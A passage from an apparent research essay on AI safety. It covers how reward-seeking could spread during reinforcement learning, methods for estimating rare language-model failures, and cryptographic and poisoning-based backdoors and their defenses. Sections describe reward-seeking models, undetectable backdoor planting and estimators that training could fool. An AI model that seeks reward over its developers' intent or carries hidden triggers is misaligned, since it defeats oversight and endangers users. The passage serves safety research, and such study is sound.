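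*Physics of RL*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, presents a toy model of this process. In one training environment, let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, S its average score when it does, and L its average score when it doesn't. The expected reward is

R = pS + (1 − p)L

If training follows the gradient of R, the log-odds of p change at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(S − L)

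Reward-seeking therefore spreads if it scores better, but very slowly while it is rare. Starting from a probability of one in a million, it takes about 1,000 times as long to become common as it does from one in a thousand. Meanwhile the model gets better at the task itself, which raises L and may remove reward-seeking's advantage before it becomes common.

More varied training can change the outcome if reasoning about reward carries over between environments and task-specific skill doesn't. Suppose each update has a tenth of its effect in every other environment. With 100 environments, the push toward reward-seeking is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as strong as with one. In the post's simulations, it took more environments for reward-seeking to become dominant when it was rarer at the start, and the relation was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post lists unrealistic assumptions,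 including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking and that the effects of different environments add up.

Teun van der Weij and six colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026). It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

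Those tests are evidence that the framework describes how traits spread in the runs they covered. An earlier experiment gives separate evidence that reward-seeking can increase during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

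*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find this effect. That is evidence about the July experiment, but it does not directly test the December framework. Olmo's training may have been too uniform, or reward-seeking too rare at the start, for the effect to appear. But a theorist could give this explanation after any negative result. It would be a prediction only if someone had measured the relevant quantities beforehand and calculated that Olmo would not become a reward-seeker.

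The prediction about varied training also isn't specific to reward-seeking. Arithmetic carries over between environments too, as one commenter on *Physics of RL* notes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. If two motives lead to the same scores in every training environment, the scores can't determine which one the model acquires. The starting model then matters a great deal, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how tendencies that are common at the start can gain the most from training.

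The framework can therefore contribute more to a warning than to a safety claim. Suppose that developers would otherwise give a planned run a 20 percent chance of producing a reward-seeker, and that they put the chance that the framework misleads them about this run at 30 percent. If it predicts a 90 percent chance, their estimate should become

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 percent

which is a good reason to change the run. If it predicts one in a thousand, their estimate falls only to about 6 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but no plausible value for such a new theory would come close to supporting a figure of one in a thousand, let alone one in a billion.

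Researchers could next test a theory on small models. *Physics of RL* proposes training simple language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, how much reward-seeking increases a model's reward and how far it generalizes. If the theory correctly predicts the outcome in these models, researchers could measure the same quantities in a frontier run and publish a forecast before the run ends.

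## Rare failures and networks shaped by training

A theory of training might predict that a reward-seeker will emerge, but many safety questions concern behavior that appears at most once in a million prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare failures will happen when people query models billions of times a day. Rare inputs can also become common after release if the world changes or an attacker looks for them.

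Rare failures are the hardest case for unproved estimates because they are far from the typical behavior that approximations describe well, and because they occur in networks that training has made very different from random ones.

### Averages and tails

As critics of learning mechanics point out, a theory can predict a model's average loss and still miss a one-in-a-million failure.

An accurate description of typical behavior doesn't help much in estimating the chance of rare failures either. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer whenever some internal score exceeds 6. If the score follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the chance is about one in a billion. Now suppose that one input in 1,000 comes from a second group, whose scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. The overall standard deviation rises by only 1.2 percent, but the chance of a score above 6 becomes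 about 1 in 8,700, more than 100,000 times as high.

Higher cumulants can reveal a second group like this one, but they can miss a very rare one. This group would raise the fourth-order cumulant from 0 to about 1.7. If the group were instead one input in a billion, always with a score of 7, it would double the original chance of a dangerous answer but change that cumulant by only about 0.000002.

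Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, reports this problem in small language models. ARC's researchers fitted a Gaussian to the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, but the Gaussian did not capture the tails.

### Three conditions

ARC uses a simple example to show how much an estimator could gain from knowing a network's structure. A program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so

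P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see all three together. Estimating the conditions separately takes about 3 million, a million for each.

Three million samples is a bare minimum. A one-in-a-million condition has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a million samples, so about three times in four at least one of the three conditions would not appear and the estimate would be zero. With 100 million samples for each condition, the typical error would be about 17 percent, and the total would still be less than a billionth of the 10¹⁸ samples.

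All of this depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose instead that each condition holds when its Gaussian score passes a high threshold, and that the three scores are slightly correlated.

| Relation between the conditions | Chance that all three hold | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁸ | – |
| Scores have correlation 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 500 times higher |
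| Scores have correlation 0.3 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | over a million times higher |
| Independent, except that one input in a billion meets all three | 10⁻⁹ | a billion times higher |

The last row is the most worrying. The exceptional inputs make up only a thousandth of the cases in which each condition holds, so the separate estimates would look normal, and even 300 million samples would probably include none of these inputs. By the flawed-argument calculation, even a one-in-a-million chance that such inputs exist would add 10⁻¹⁵ to the total, 1,000 times ARC's figure.

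ARC presents the example as a simplification, but no estimator can correct for a dependence that nobody has found.

### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model scoring a particular token highest as the next token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or Python tokens ending in a colon, with each token drawn independently. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so naive sampling would almost always give zero.

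They compared four methods:

- Two methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution q that favors the target token, then multiply each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, to correct for the change. One of them, ITGIS, adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also favor combinations of tokens.
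- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It presumes that the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.
- A simple baseline fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The loss for an estimate p̂ of a true probability p was p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The table gives averages over the eight distributions.

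| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All four methods beat naive sampling, importance sampling by the most and the Gaussian fit only barely. The estimates were still rough, since a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is too low by a factor of about 4 or too high by a factor of about 11. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens' true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

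QLD improved with more samples but leveled off at a higher loss than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to its independence assumption, since more samples should have removed the other main source of error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. In ARC's example, a hidden dependence makes the estimate too low. An auditor therefore can't assume in advance whether presuming independence will overestimate the risk, which is the safer error, or underestimate it.

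Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method breaks a rare event into more likely steps, each bringing the target's score closer to the top. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. Parulekar and Liu call the estimates diagnostic evidence and not certified bounds, partly because the method samples from a fitted distribution that may not match the model's real activity.

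Importance sampling has a more basic limit, because it has to find inputs that cause the failure. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, yet treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Adversarial training, which searches for bad inputs and trains the model on them, has the same limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues for estimates that don't require testing the model on concrete inputs.

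Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could put new dates on old newspaper articles, but the model might notice other details that don't fit. With a good estimator of the chance of failure, they could instead randomize details such as the president's name and train the model to lower the estimate. The distribution would only need to have some chance of producing a convincing article. The estimate would not equal the chance of failure in 2032, because the testers draw the details independently, whereas in a genuine newspaper they would all be right at once.

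### Dependence created by training or by an attacker

The obvious objection to presuming independence is that training can create the correlations that the presumption leaves out. For example, a harmful plan could depend on many units that each look harmless. The objection is stronger for ARC's proposal because ARC would train the model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe. If the estimator misses some kind of dependence, this training could lower the estimate without lowering the true chance.

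Someone could use cryptography to hide such a structure on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. For certain models that use random features, they also constructed a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the weights and the training data. To plant it, the attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers.

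Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which the defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives:

1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
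4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

They proved that a defender with unlimited computing power almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in the attacker's class can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from samples of the one it received, then takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input. If d is a million and ε is one in a billion, the chance of a mistake is 0.1 percent, up to a constant factor.

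This defense can take exponential time. If programs can be obfuscated, as most cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against general circuits, even when f and f* differ on a single input. Small decision trees are an exception when the inputs are uniformly random. A leaf 30 branchings deep receives about one input in a billion, so the defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf that deep.

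These attackers can choose the function directly, which ordinary training does not allow. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples cannot make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover. A training run that installs the rule learns it from labeled examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples could learn it by repeating the run.

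Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it on new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed near the 50 percent expected by chance.

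This makes it less likely that ordinary training would produce a cryptographically hidden trigger. But the theorem assumes the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor searching for an unknown failure doesn't have. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness.

### Following the structure as it forms

ARC plans to record each structure as training adds it, instead of analyzing only the finished network. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a training program turns a random seed into weights. A second program receives the same seed and produces the explanation, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. This explanation can include facts that the weights alone don't reveal. For example, if the training program tried many random networks and kept the one with the most unusual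 average output, the explanation could include that selection step.

In 2025 ARC described partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the output weights. ARC planned to approximate the network by a polynomial, record the polynomial's coefficients during training, and calculate the output's cumulants from them, but it had a method for the last step only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. It chose this approach over cumulant propagation because high-order cumulants can be the largest ones in these networks.

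Much of the wider plan does not exist yet. ARC's June 2026 essay is frank about the missing parts:

- ARC has no general method for detecting structure during training, or settled format for passing it to an estimator.
- It has no mathematical definition of the behavior it wants to reward. The essay's author considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.
- It can't yet tell whether an output looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and the author doubts that anyone at ARC can explain how it would work.

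Even a complete version would not help an auditor who receives a model without a record of its training, such as one downloaded from another developer.

### Worst-case bounds

A proof needs no presumption about dependence. If each of ARC's three conditions has a chance of 10⁻⁶, the chance that all three hold is at most 10⁻⁶, however training or an attacker has arranged the network. This bound holds for every row of the table above, but it is a trillion times larger than ARC's estimate. A verifier could tighten the bound by proving a fact about the network, such as that two of the conditions can never hold together.

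For trained networks, such proofs are still too loose or take too much computation. Even the cubic proofs for the max-of-four networks could not rule out errors on 4.7 percent of inputs on average, which is 47,000 times a rate of one in a million. Checking every input would be exact, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. Verification is still difficult even for tiny vision transformers and small changes to given images.

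### What would change minds

A fair test would use trained networks whose failure rates the organizers know. The organizers would plant rare failures in some of them, including failures that require several dependent conditions. Contestants would receive the weights and the training record, but no triggers or known probabilities for calibration. They would submit their estimates before seeing the true failure rates.

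Skeptics of heuristic arguments would have good reason to reconsider if an estimator consistently predicted failure rates as low as one in a billion to within a factor of ten, using much less computation than importance sampling. It would also have to stay accurate after the organizers trained the networks to lower its estimates. ARC's rare-event results on random networks can't settle this, because those networks were untrained. If estimators kept failing on small networks even with the full training record, that would be strong evidence against ARC's plan.

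People who doubt that proof can scale should reconsider if someone proves that a trained transformer fails on fewer than one in a million inputs from a stated distribution with far too many possible inputs to check. Producing the proof should take no more compute than training did. A language model with a few million parameters would be enough, provided that nobody had simplified its task to make the proof possible.
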